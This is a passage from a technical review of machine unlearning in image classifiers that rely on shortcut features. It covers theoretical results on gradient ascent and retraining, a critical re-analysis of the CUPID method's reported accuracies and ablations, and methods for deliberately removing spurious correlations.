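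Gradient ascent starts slowly because the original model is confident about the forgotten examples, which makes their gradients tiny. While $b$ is negligible, gradient ascent reduces the shortcut weight exactly as fast as the original training increased it, so undoing the shortcut takes about as long as learning it did.

Theorem 4.3 makes this precise. Train the original and retrained models for the same time $T$, and let $\tau$ be the time that gradient ascent needs to reach the retrained model's ratio of shortcut to XOR. As $T$ grows, $\tau/T$ approaches

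$$\int_0^\infty e^{-z-q\sinh(kz)}\,dz,\qquad\text{with } q=(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2 \text{ and } k=\frac{2(1-\varepsilon)}{c^2}.$$

The integral is always below 1, and it approaches 1 when the starting weights are very small or the shortcut is very strong. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $c=1$, it is about 0.91 for $\delta=0.1$ and 0.33 for $\delta=1$. Accepting a less complete switch to XOR would not help much, because nearly all the time goes into the slow start, and the limit in the appendix is the same for any fixed target ratio.

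However, the theorem measures optimisation time rather than computation. Gradient ascent processes only the forget set, which is one ninth the size of the retain set when it makes up 10% of the training data. If both procedures use the same step size and all their data at every step, gradient ascent that runs for 91% of the retraining time needs only about 10% of the computation.

### How long the switch takes

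Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 describe what happens as training time goes to infinity, but finite training can look very different. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $c=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, training the original model until its shortcut weight is 10 takes about 22,000 units of time, where one unit is roughly one gradient step of size 1 on all the data. The table follows from the equations of Dolgova and colleagues.

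| | Time | Shortcut weight $a$ | XOR weight $b$ | $\lambda_s/\lambda_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22,000 | 10.0 | 0 | Infinite |
| Retrained model | 22,000 | 10.0 | 0.04 | 420,000 |
| Gradient ascent, when it matches retraining | 14,200 | 8.9 | 0.03 | 420,000 |
| Random labels, when they match retraining | 2 | 8.9 | 0.03 | 420,000 |
| Random labels, in the limit | – | 6.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

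After the same training time as the original, the retrained model still relies almost entirely on the shortcut. Unlearning with random labels matches the retrained model's ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength after two units of time. Continuing longer produces far too much XOR, whereas Theorem 4.2 states that it produces too little. The theorem's comparison holds only once the retrained model's ratio has fallen below 4.5, which takes about $10^{22}$ units of training. XOR becomes stronger than the shortcut after about $3\times10^{26}$ units.

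XOR takes far longer to overtake the shortcut when the deletion is smaller. With a forget share of 1% and the other settings unchanged, it needs more than $10^{300}$ units of training time. The claim that an arbitrarily small deletion can change the feature therefore holds only if training time is unlimited.

Part of the delay occurs because the steps of plain gradient flow shrink exponentially as the model gains confidence. An optimiser that kept every step the same length would follow the same path without slowing down. At a 10% forget share, XOR overtakes the shortcut once the shortcut weight reaches about 50, which could take this optimiser thousands of steps instead of $10^{26}$. Optimisers such as Adam would follow a different path, which the theorems do not cover.

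### What exact cancellation contributes

Dolgova and colleagues always assume an exact balance between the two groups, which real data would almost never have, but their equations can also be applied without it. Suppose the product of the signs has scale 1 in both groups, the forget share is 10%, and $c$ and $\delta$ are as before. The retained examples now influence XOR more than the forgotten ones do, so the original model learns some of it.

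The original model learns little of XOR because the forgotten examples have XOR reversed and push the XOR weight $b$ down more strongly as it grows. This weight levels off at about 1.1, while the shortcut weight keeps growing and reaches 6.4 after 1,000 units of time. A model retrained for the same time without the forgotten examples has a shortcut weight of 3.5 and an XOR weight of 5.7, so it gives XOR more weight than the shortcut and misclassifies the forgotten examples.

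The switch therefore doesn't depend on exact cancellation. It is also much faster without the rescaling, which had made XOR very faint in the retained data. But the original model now has a weak version of XOR, so to match retraining, an unlearning method would have to strengthen it about fivefold, which is a less striking requirement than learning a feature from nothing.

### One weight against two

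The form of the network matters more than the balance. The shortcut has one weight, while XOR uses products of two. If the shortcut also had two multiplied weights, $a_1a_2s$, with small starting values, it would grow exponentially too. Its growth rate would be proportional to $c$, while XOR's is proportional to $\varepsilon$. With $c=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the shortcut would grow faster than XOR, and retraining would not drop it.

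*The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general account of this effect, covering networks in which some weights must grow faster than others to enlarge the output by the same factor. In the quadratic network, doubling the shortcut's contribution requires doubling $a$, but doubling XOR's contribution requires increasing $u$ and $v$ by only about 41%. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that gradient flow discards the faster-growing weights when the model can fit the data without them. This appears to apply to the shortcut weight, since XOR alone fits the retain set. Their main theorem assumes that the faster-growing weights are needed, so it does not establish whether gradient flow would discard the shortcut here.

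In an ordinary network, the shortcut passes through several layers, just as the core feature does. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses such a network, with two layers of weights and the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. The label is again an XOR of two signs. A third input is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

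LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, in a ReLU network, the shortcut grows first and then suppresses XOR if the conflicting examples are rare enough. Accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and to zero on conflicting ones, even with enough training data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. But in the quadratic network of Dolgova and colleagues, XOR prevails over the shortcut even though the retain set has no conflicting examples. The two results don't formally contradict each other, because LaBonte and Muthukumar follow training for a limited time and Dolgova and colleagues let it continue indefinitely. Still, the ReLU network is closer to those used in practice, and its result is a reason to doubt that retraining would usually drop a perfect shortcut.

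With more conflicting examples, the picture changes. In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 neurons, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that XOR could overtake the shortcut, although the network never fully lost the shortcut. Some neurons specialised in XOR and others in the shortcut. In a simplified model of one neuron, XOR grows at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

once the shortcut has settled. The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do, and it tends to zero as they disappear. In this account, a network learns the core feature because some examples contradict the shortcut. A deletion that leaves no such examples gives it little reason to do so.

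### Evidence from trained networks

Dolgova and colleagues do not show a trained network switching from a shortcut to a core feature after a deletion. In their main CIFAR-100 experiment, retraining both added and removed features, but nobody identified those features. After deleting the pictures with blue or green borders, Dolgova and colleagues did not test whether the retrained network relied less on the border.

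Experiments on removing bias come somewhat closer. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a network on a selected 10% of the Waterbirds training images. They report that accuracy on the worst-performing group was 11.33% higher than with ordinary training on the full set. So training on less data can make a network depend less on the background. But they chose the images to represent every group well, including birds on the "wrong" background, whereas the construction's retain set has no conflicting examples. The gain also doesn't show that the network learned a new feature, because the original network may already have represented the birds but given them too little weight.

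*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* reported in 2022 that two approximate unlearning methods left a shortcut in place. After the images carrying a planted pattern were deleted, neither continued training on the remaining data nor an influence-based update removed the pattern's link to a class. Those images had created the link, so a successful method only had to remove it.

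The coloured digits would allow a direct test. An experimenter could keep the retain set of Block and colleagues, where colour and shape both give the right label, and relabel each forgotten image with the class its colour indicates. Colour would then match the label in every image, but shape only in the retain set, as in the construction of Dolgova and colleagues. The retrained model would be unchanged because the retain set is the same. Block and colleagues expect that model to follow colour, whereas a network that behaved like the quadratic one would end up following shape. The test on red 0s and green 1s described earlier would show which feature the retrained model follows.

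## When a method forgets the shortcut instead of the class

A model that has correctly forgotten a class should fail to recognise images of that class on any background. Kwon and colleagues report that when the original model relies on the background, gradient ascent seems to erase the background cue and leave knowledge of the class in place. They propose a method, CUPID, to prevent this. Their loss curves and a linear probe support their explanation of what gradient ascent erases, but the accuracies in their results tables suggest the opposite.

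### Deleting a class from a biased model

The experiments used a ResNet-50 trained for ten epochs on each of three datasets, Waterbirds, BAR (Biased Action Recognition) and Biased NICO++. In each dataset, the scene correlates with the class. One class from each was chosen at random for the model to try to forget. Every unlearning method ran for one epoch, using AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a tenth of the initial rate in the original training.

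During unlearning with gradient ascent (NegGrad), they tracked the loss separately for aligned and conflicting images of the deleted class. The loss rose much higher on the conflicting images, so the aligned images, which the model had learned first, were harder to forget. They also report that the loss on the conflicting images dropped sharply at some point and that accuracy on them rose, although gradient ascent was supposed to lower accuracy.

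Their explanation is that the original model mostly follows a rule such as "water means waterbird", and weakening that rule is an easy way to raise the loss on most of the forget set. A waterbird in a forest can then become easier to recognise, because its background counts less against it.

The third piece of evidence is that a probe for the bias label, meaning the background or context of each image, was significantly less accurate on the unlearned model than on the original. Shortcut unlearning here means that unlearning a class mainly removes the model's reliance on the shortcut, rather than the core features of the class.

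### Which images the model still recognises

On the Waterbirds test set, NegGrad leaves a forget accuracy of 23.49%. Accuracy on aligned and conflicting images differs by 43.37 points, and the higher of the two is 45.18%, so the lower must be 1.81%. The table does not show which group is which. If the conflicting images are at 45%, the aligned images were not harder to forget. If the conflicting images are at 2%, their reported improvement had probably disappeared by the end of the run.

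The training-set results show which group is which. NegGrad's overall forget accuracy there is 34.96%, and its accuracy on the two groups is 36.41% and 7.24%. The overall figure is so close to 36.41% that the group with that accuracy must make up about 95% of the images. Aligned images are the majority by design, so their accuracy is 36.41% and that of the conflicting images is 7.24%. The model is very unlikely to reverse this order on test images.

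Kwon and colleagues state a ratio of 99.5 aligned images to 0.5 conflicting ones, but the Waterbirds training percentages for all eight unlearning methods fit 1,321 aligned images and 69 conflicting ones, a ratio of about 95 to 5. The 7.24% is therefore five of the 69 conflicting images.

The next table gives each group's accuracy on Waterbirds, calculated from the reported gaps. Bad Teaching trains the model to imitate an incompetent teacher on the forget set. Boundary Shrink relabels each forgotten image with the nearest wrong class, Boundary Expand assigns it to an extra class, and DELETE uses distillation to move the model's outputs on the forget set away from those of the original model.

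| | Training, aligned (%) | Training, conflicting (%) | Test, higher group (%) | Test, lower group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 36.4 | 7.2 | 45.2 | 1.8 |
| Random labels | 19.1 | 1.4 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| Bad Teaching | 91.7 | 23.2 | 89.2 | 22.9 |
| Boundary Shrink | 27.8 | 1.4 | 34.9 | 0.6 |
| Boundary Expand | 20.9 | 2.9 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| SalUn | 38.1 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 2.4 |
| DELETE | 19.3 | 1.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
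| CUPID | 7.3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

Every method leaves the aligned training images easier to recognise than the conflicting ones, and the same is true on BAR and Biased NICO++. This is consistent with the first finding, that the aligned images are harder to forget, but doesn't prove it. A model that relied on the background would have recognised fewer of the conflicting images even before unlearning, and Kwon and colleagues don't report the original model's accuracy on either group.

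The paradoxical improvement is harder to find. An accuracy of 1.81% on the conflicting test images is an improvement only if the original model scored even lower. Ordinary training on Waterbirds can do better. In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on data with about 5% conflicting images, and even its worst group had an accuracy of 11.8%. Unless Kwon and colleagues' original model was much worse than that, NegGrad lowered accuracy on the conflicting images overall, and any rise was temporary.

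The final model also doesn't behave like one that has lost the shortcut. It recognises nearly half of the birds on their usual background and almost none on the other, whereas a model that no longer used the background but could still recognise the bird would have similar accuracy on both. Kwon and colleagues treat such a gap as a clear sign of shortcut unlearning, but a gap in favour of aligned images suggests that the model's remaining ability to recognise the class depends on the background.

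The model may still have relied less on the background at some point during unlearning. NegGrad doesn't use the retain set, so its single epoch on Waterbirds covers 1,390 images in batches of 64, which is only 22 steps. Both tables describe the model at the end of that epoch. Reporting each group's accuracy at every step, over several runs, would show whether the improvement is real and how long it lasts.

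### A simpler explanation of the gap

Even if unlearning did nothing specific to the shortcut, the model could still classify aligned images correctly while misclassifying conflicting ones. Suppose there are two classes, and the original model scores the correct class 6 points above the other on an aligned image but only 2 points above it on a conflicting image. If unlearning lowers the score of that class by 4 points on every image, the model still classifies the aligned image correctly but now misclassifies the conflicting one.

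| | Lead before | Lead after | Loss before | Loss after | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned image | 6 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.13 | Correct |
| Conflicting image | 2 | −2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | Wrong |

The loss rises far more on the conflicting image, and only that image gets a new label. This reproduces the slow forgetting of aligned images, even though both images lost exactly the same amount.

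Lowering the head's bias term for the class is one way to produce this uniform drop. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes unlearned models in which the forgotten class has a much lower bias than the retained ones, and Hatami and colleagues found strongly negative biases after several unlearning methods. The bias term alone can't be the cause on Waterbirds, though, because AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so 22 steps would move the bias by only about 0.0002. Small changes to thousands of other weights could still add up to a similar drop in the score.

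*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* shows that accuracy can rise sharply without the model losing or learning a feature. One of its methods sets CLIP's text vector for "young woman" to zero and leaves the image encoder unchanged. In one version of CLIP, this raised accuracy on old women by 71 points, because the model had labeled most of them "young woman" and that label was now gone. The gain was in a retained category, so it isn't the effect that Kwon and colleagues describe.

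A uniform drop in the score doesn't explain why accuracy on the conflicting images would rise, even briefly. If the drop came entirely from the head, it also wouldn't explain the lower probe accuracy, because the probe doesn't use the head. The probe result is therefore the more important evidence for shortcut unlearning.

### What the bias probe can establish

As with the coloured digits, a probe trained on biased data can predict the shortcut from the core feature, in this case "water" from the waterbird. If its accuracy falls, the representation may have lost information about the bird, which is the intended result. Kwon and colleagues don't say which images they used to train the probe.

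Their claim also compares two features, so testing it requires two probes, one for the background and one for the class. Unlearning might damage the representation in general and make both harder to read. The result would fit the definition of shortcut unlearning only if probe accuracy fell a lot for the background and only a little for the class.

The probe results compare the unlearned model only with the original, and a comparison with a retrained model is needed to show how much of the fall in probe accuracy is correct. In BAR and Biased NICO++, the shortcut still predicts the remaining classes after the deletion, so representing the place or context would help a retrained model classify images. A large fall in probe accuracy would therefore be an error. In Waterbirds, only one label remains, so a retrained model could classify every image without representing either the background or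 the bird.

Lu and Ji used a better-controlled probe, which predicts the background separately within each class and so can't use the class as a clue. They applied it to a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds and to the models produced by seven methods meant to reduce its reliance on the background. Four of these methods were NegGrad+, SCRUB, SalUn and SSD, which they had adapted to make the background unpredictable from the features within a class. Probe accuracy was 85.0% for the ordinary model and averaged 84.6% for the seven methods.

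So even methods aimed directly at the background left it almost as easy to read as before. It would be surprising if NegGrad, which wasn't aimed at the background, removed it in a few steps. The comparison is limited because Lu and Ji wanted to preserve both classes, and because one of their seven methods retrains only the last layer, so it can't change the features.

They also checked whether the head could still use the background. For each test image, they estimated the part of the representation that separates the two backgrounds within its class, tripled it, and passed the result to the model's head. With their version of NegGrad+, the share of conflicting images that received the background's label rose from 49.6% to 86.5%. Changes along random directions had almost no effect on accuracy. A method can therefore reduce errors caused by the shortcut while leaving the shortcut readable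 in the representation and usable by the head.

The heatmaps of Kwon and colleagues fit this result better than they fit shortcut unlearning. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the score of a class, and report that models unlearned with most existing methods still responded to the background or other biased features. A model that had erased the shortcut should respond mainly to the object. The conflict with shortcut unlearning may be smaller than it looks, because heatmaps are usually scaled separately for each image, so a weak remaining response can look as bright as a strong one. The heatmaps are also selected examples, but they provide no evidence that the background cue was gone.

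### How CUPID works

CUPID stands for Causal Unlearning via Pathway Identification and Disentanglement, where "causal" refers to the core features of the class. The method uses only the forget set and doesn't need background labels. It has three stages.

**Partitioning the forget set.** CUPID first measures how sharply the loss on each image $x_i$ rises when the weights move a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that increases it fastest:

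$$\omega(x_i)=L(\theta_o+\eta\,u_i,\;x_i)-L(\theta_o,x_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the gradient of the loss on $x_i$, scaled to length 1. The images with the top 5% of these sharpness values form the "causal" subset, and the rest form the "bias" subset. The idea is that a model fits images it can classify by the shortcut in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Kwon and colleagues found that the aligned images did cluster near zero sharpness, while the conflicting ones were spread over a much wider range.

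For a small step, $\omega(x_i)$ is approximately $\eta\,\|\nabla L(\theta_o,x_i)\|$, the step size times the length of the gradient. With $\eta=0.001$, the score therefore mostly measures how poorly the model fits an image. This is a sensible way to look for conflicting images, but it also picks out blurred pictures, unusual poses and wrong labels. If 0.5% of the forget set is conflicting, at most a tenth of the images in the top 5% subset can be. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and report that 5% worked better than a smaller, purer subset, perhaps because the additional images make the average gradient more stable.

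**Choosing the weights.** CUPID next estimates how much each weight matters for the causal subset:

$$s_j=\tfrac12\,\theta_{o,j}^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[H_{jj}\big],$$

where $H_{jj}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, averaged over the subset. The formula comes from work on pruning networks and approximates how much the loss would rise if someone set the weight to zero. The half of the weights with the highest scores form the causal pathway, and the mask $m_c$ is 1 for these and 0 for the others. The other half form the bias pathway. The score does not take account of how much a weight matters for the bias subset, so a weight that is important for both features goes into the causal pathway.

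**Splitting the gradient.** Let $g_f$ be the gradient on the whole forget set and $g_c$ the average gradient on the causal subset. CUPID separates $g_f$ into a part along $g_c$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$g_{\text{proj}}=\frac{g_f\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c,\qquad g_{\text{bias}}=g_f-g_{\text{proj}}.$$

It applies one part to each pathway:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\big[\omega\,g_{\text{proj}}\odot m_c+g_{\text{bias}}\odot(1-m_c)\big],$$

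where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The plus sign makes this a form of gradient ascent, and the factor $\omega$ gives more weight to images with high sharpness.

An example with two weights shows that CUPID is not simply a more selective version of gradient ascent. If $g_f=(3,1)$ and $g_c=(1,1)$, then $g_{\text{proj}}=(2,2)$ and $g_{\text{bias}}=(1,-1)$. With the first weight in the causal pathway and the second in the bias pathway, the update is proportional to $(2\omega,-1)$. Ordinary gradient ascent would increase both weights, but CUPID decreases the second, a change that on its own lowers the loss on the forget set.

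### What CUPID achieves

The table gives test accuracies in percent for the retrained model, four of the seven competing methods and CUPID.

| | Waterbirds, forget | Waterbirds, retain | BAR, forget | BAR, retain | Biased NICO++, forget | Biased NICO++, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 93.84 | 0.00 | 77.93 |
| NegGrad | 23.49 | 99.30 | 30.26 | 90.60 | 28.00 | 74.95 |
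| Random labels | 9.34 | 100.00 | 36.44 | 90.84 | 25.55 | 75.56 |
| SalUn | 15.06 | 99.21 | 53.96 | 92.53 | 50.94 | 77.49 |
| DELETE | 8.73 | 100.00 | 34.38 | 92.53 | 22.95 | 76.66 |
| CUPID | 6.02 | 100.00 | 3.75 | 88.19 | 8.34 | 73.63 |

CUPID has the lowest forget accuracy on all three datasets, by a wide margin on BAR and Biased NICO++. It also has the lowest retain accuracy of any method on those two datasets, 5.7 and 4.3 points below the retrained model. These gaps are moderate, but they mean that CUPID's changes affect more than the deleted class.

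CUPID's advantage over DELETE is small on Waterbirds. The percentages fit a test set with 166 images of the deleted class on each background. On one background, the classifier still recognises 20 of the 166 images after CUPID and 29 after DELETE. On the other, it recognises none after either method. Every Waterbirds test accuracy for the deleted class corresponds to a whole number of images, which suggests that the results come from single runs, and a difference of nine images could easily change with another run.

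Kwon and colleagues describe the BAR and Biased NICO++ test sets as evenly split, but the reported forget accuracies almost equal those of the group with higher accuracy, as they would if that group made up 99.5% of the images. CUPID's 8.34% on Biased NICO++ fits neither an even split nor a 99.5% share. Weighting the two groups equally gives CUPID forget accuracies of about 2.3% on BAR and 7.2% on Biased NICO++, compared with 21.3% and 18.2% for NegGrad. CUPID still ranks first, so the uncertainty affects the size of its lead more than the ranking.

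CUPID leaves the model able to recognise fewer images than NegGrad does, but those it still recognises come more disproportionately from one group. Its low forget accuracy therefore doesn't show that it corrects the imbalance between groups. The accuracy gap between groups can't be larger than the accuracy of the better-recognised group, so methods that forget more tend to have a smaller gap. Dividing the gap by that accuracy allows for this. The result is 100% for CUPID and 96% for NegGrad on Waterbirds, 77% and 59% on BAR, and 93% and 70% on Biased NICO++.

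The comparison may also favour CUPID because every method ran for one epoch at the same learning rate. NegGrad has no natural stopping point, so it could have reached a lower forget accuracy with more steps, while losing some accuracy on the retained classes. A fairer test would run every method to the same forget accuracy, then compare retain accuracy and the gap.

### Ablations that don't add up

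Kwon and colleagues run an ablation to find out which parts of CUPID matter. They start with NegGrad on the Waterbirds training set and add CUPID's three components in turn.

| | Forget accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Highest group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 34.96 | 29.17 | 36.41 |
| With partitioning | 20.38 | 21.11 | 14.58 |
| With partitioning and pathways | 14.56 | 15.20 | 12.78 |
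| All three components | 6.91 | 7.27 | 7.27 |

The two middle rows are impossible under the paper's definitions. Overall accuracy is an average of the two groups' accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one, and neither can the gap between the two groups. The rows may contain a copying error or results from different runs, but they can't show how much each component contributes.

A second ablation, on test images, applies the core-feature gradient $g_{\text{proj}}$ and the bias gradient $g_{\text{bias}}$ separately. Using $g_{\text{proj}}$ alone gives a reported forget accuracy of 12.77%, but the gap and the highest accuracy in the same row imply group accuracies of 25.24% and 12.47%, which average 18.9%. For $g_{\text{bias}}$ alone, the reported figure is 17.73% and the implied average is 16.3%. The core-feature gradient therefore produces more forgetting by the reported figures, but the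 bias gradient produces slightly more by the averages.

The third ablation keeps the partition but removes sharpness as a weight in the update. Forget accuracy on the Waterbirds test images rises from 6.02% to 17.77%, which is worse than random labelling or DELETE. Much of CUPID's advantage on this dataset therefore seems to come from giving more weight to images that the model fits poorly. Testing ordinary gradient ascent with the same weights would show whether the separate pathways are needed.

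### Related and later work

Kwon and colleagues' claim to be the first to investigate unlearning under data bias is too broad, since De Min and colleagues had already studied deletions concentrated in one group, including on Waterbirds. The newer question is what happens when someone deletes a whole class from a model that recognises it largely by a shortcut.

Later papers approach this question in other ways without repeating the experiment. Dolgova and colleagues give a mathematical example with almost the opposite outcome, in which random labelling leaves the shortcut dominant in the long run, whereas retraining removes it. The two results are compatible because that example deletes a subgroup drawn from both classes, while Kwon and colleagues delete one class. Together they suggest that how an unlearning method affects a shortcut depends on which examples it has to forget.

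*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PURGE, a method for models that combine images and text. It tries to remove the link between an object and its usual background while keeping the model's ability to recognise the object. One version makes two masked copies of each picture, using the copies that show only the object as the retain set and the copies that show only the background as the forget set.

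The same masked pictures could test whether NegGrad causes shortcut unlearning. An experimenter would run the model on pictures of water without the bird and pictures of the bird without its background, before and after using NegGrad to delete waterbirds. If the model had lost the shortcut and kept the class, it would stop labelling empty water as "waterbird" but would still recognise the bird alone. If it still relied on the shortcut, empty water would continue to raise the "waterbird" score.

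## Removing a shortcut on purpose

Kwon and colleagues worried that a classifier might accidentally lose a shortcut while keeping the class it was meant to forget. Sometimes a developer wants to remove the shortcut and keep the class, so that a classifier still recognises birds, for example, but ignores a red patch in the corner of the picture. Lu and Ji call this association unlearning, because it targets the link between a class and an attribute. A developer can try to remove the images that carry the shortcut, the shortcut's estimated influence on the weights, or a single weight in the head.

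### Deleting the patched birds

Aylapuram and colleagues took the first approach with the red-patched birds of CIFAR-10, which are half of the training birds. They compared retraining with four approximate methods:

- Gradient ascent raises the loss on the patched birds and lowers it on the retained images, with equal weight on each.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices in the last convolutional block.
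- SCRUB uses the retrained model as its teacher here, instead of the original model.
- The counterfactual method masks the patch and trains the model to treat the masked and unmasked pictures alike. It is a loose variant of one that Chen, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (2023).

The last column gives the reduction in the gap between groups, compared with the original model. A negative figure means that the gap grew.

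| | Accuracy on patched birds (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Reduction in gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 87.4 | 85.5 | – |
| Retrained model | 14.1 | 83.1 | 75.7 | 83.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 45.3 | 85.8 | 78.3 | −9.5 |
| LoRA | 48.7 | 84.8 | 79.0 | 30.3 |
| SCRUB | 45.3 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 22.1 |
| Counterfactual method | 74.7 | 85.8 | 80.4 | −34.7 |

If the aim is to keep the bird class, low accuracy on patched birds is not a success, because the images still show birds. A model that ignored the patch would recognise patched and unpatched birds equally often.

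Aylapuram and colleagues report two gaps, one in how often the model predicts a class (demographic parity) and one in its error rates (equalised odds). On this dataset, both gaps change by the same percentage in each row. That would happen if the researchers scored only birds, because "bird" is then always the right answer. In that case, the retrained model's gap is at most 16.7% of 99.8 points, or about 17 points. If the scores come from similar images, the retrained model recognises at most about 31% of unpatched birds. The fall of almost ten points in test accuracy fits this, since birds are a tenth of CIFAR-10. So much of the retrained model's even treatment may come from its failure to recognise most birds.

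The same thing happened more clearly on CelebA, where the task was to detect smiling. Gradient ascent reduced the two gaps between men and women by 97% and 98%, but test accuracy fell from 94.2% to 50.9%. A model that gives everyone the same answer would have no gap, yet Aylapuram and colleagues' combined score ranks gradient ascent first on this dataset.

They suggest that gradient ascent failed on the patch because the model found other cues tied to it. Another possibility is that the patch began to count against "bird", since the method trains the model to get patched birds wrong. They attribute the counterfactual method's failure to its one-sided examples, which made the absence of a patch a new shortcut. Adding the patch to other classes as well might have prevented this. The approximate methods also saved almost no time. Retraining took 210 seconds, and only LoRA was faster, at 198.

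### Estimating the influence of the bias

Fast Model Debias, the original method of Chen and colleagues, uses pairs of examples that differ in the shortcut but share a label. For coloured digits, the second image is the same digit in another colour. For CelebA, it is a real photograph of someone of the other gender, with the same label and as many other attributes in common as possible. The procedure has four steps:

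1. Measure the bias as the average absolute difference between the model's predictions on the two members of a pair, from 0 to 1.
2. Estimate how much each training example contributes to that bias, using an influence function.
3. Pick the most harmful examples, or use pairs from outside the training set instead.
4. Update the weights once, with

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_o+\sum_i H^{-1}\big(\nabla L(c_i)-\nabla L(\bar c_i)\big),$$

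where $c_i$ is the biased example, $\bar c_i$ is its counterpart and $H$ is the Hessian. The first gradient raises the loss on the biased example, and the second lowers it on the counterpart.

| | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 0.5% conflicting | 38.6 | 71.7 | 0.586 | 0.303 |
| Coloured digits, 1% conflicting | 51.3 | 80.0 | 0.493 | 0.204 |
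| Coloured digits, 5% conflicting | 77.6 | 89.3 | 0.259 | 0.119 |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 47.4 | 87.2 | 0.421 | 0.072 |

With 0.5% conflicting digits, the update took 59 seconds and used 5,000 examples. Three methods that retrain the model took 661 to 1,799 seconds and used 50,000 examples.

The recoloured digits are new conflicting examples, so this correction relies on extra data, not just deletion. But the extra data may not have been essential. In a comparison that probably used a simple classifier of 3s and 8s, deleting the most harmful training examples raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.7%. Replacing them with conflicting examples raised it to 91.2%, and using outside pairs raised it to 90.4%. The main advantage of the outside pairs was speed, since they took 0.06 seconds and the other methods took 37 to 40. Most of the harmful examples were aligned, so deleting them gave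 the few conflicting ones more influence.

Chen and colleagues updated only the last layer, so the representation did not change, and a probe for colour would give the same result before and after the update. In a separate test on coloured digits, updating two layers gave slightly higher accuracy than updating one, but updating three gave lower accuracy.

### Changing one weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, go further and change only one weight for each class. They treat the shortcut as if it were a class of its own:

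1. Copy the model and train a new last layer on the copy to recognise the shortcut, such as a water or land background. The other layers stay frozen.
2. Score each connection in that layer by its activations and gradients, favouring connections that respond to few classes. Choose the one with the highest score.
3. Return to the original model and find the same connection. If its weight is $w_j$ and the whole column of the head is $w$, compute

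$$w_j'=-\frac{\|w\|^2-w_j^2+1}{w_j}.$$

4. Replace $w_j$ with the mixture $r\,w_j'+(1-r)\,w_j$, where $r$ is the "neutralisation rate".

The formula makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. For a column with weights 0.5 and 1, changing the first weight gives $w_j'=-4$. The full edit therefore reverses the connection and makes it eight times as strong, instead of switching it off. Here the weight is zero at $r=1/9$, and any higher rate reverses its sign.

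The paper's chosen rates were 13% for Waterbirds and 65% for CelebA, assuming its "13" and "65" are percentages. At 65%, the formula reverses the sign of any weight with a magnitude below about 1.36, which is large for a head with 2,048 inputs. The connection may therefore work in reverse in the edited CelebA model, perhaps offsetting the shortcut's remaining influence through other weights.

| | Worst-group accuracy before (%) | After (%) | Gap to average before (points) | After |
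|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3 | 93.2 | 24.4 | 1.9 |
| CelebA | 48.8 | 84.9 | 47.1 | 5.4 |
| MetaShift | 62.1 | 78.3 | 10.8 | 0.1 |

MetaShift is a cat-and-dog test in which the background differs between training and testing. The gains are large for such a small change. However, Hakemi and colleagues choose $r$ by checking which group does worst, which requires group labels for at least some images, although their comparison lists the method as needing none.

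The method also needs a connection that is fairly specific to the shortcut. In a test on a network that sorted digits into odd and even, they removed one digit at a time, and the method worked for every digit except 3. They suggest that this is because 3 shares all its features with 8. A shortcut that overlaps heavily with the core feature would presumably cause the same problem.

### Bringing the shortcut back

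Gao and colleagues used probes to recover forgotten classes from the representation. Lu and Ji ask whether the model's own head can still use a shortcut that it seems to have unlearned. Their Association Restoration Test requires labels for both class and attribute, and works as follows:

1. Within each class, average the representations of each attribute group, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.
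2. Subtract one average from the other, after halving the part that also separates the classes. The result, scaled to length 1, is the association direction $u_c$.
3. Skip the class if the two groups barely differ along $u_c$ or if either has fewer than 20 examples.
4. For each test image of class $c$, amplify its deviation from the class mean $\mu_c$ along that direction:

$$h'=h+\beta\,u_c u_c^\top(h-\mu_c).$$

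5. Pass $h'$ through the original head and compare the predictions with those for $h$.

With the default $\beta=2$, step 4 triples the deviation. Lu and Ji then record how much worst-group accuracy falls and how much shortcut errors rise. A shortcut error occurs when the classifier gives a conflicting image the label its attribute suggests.

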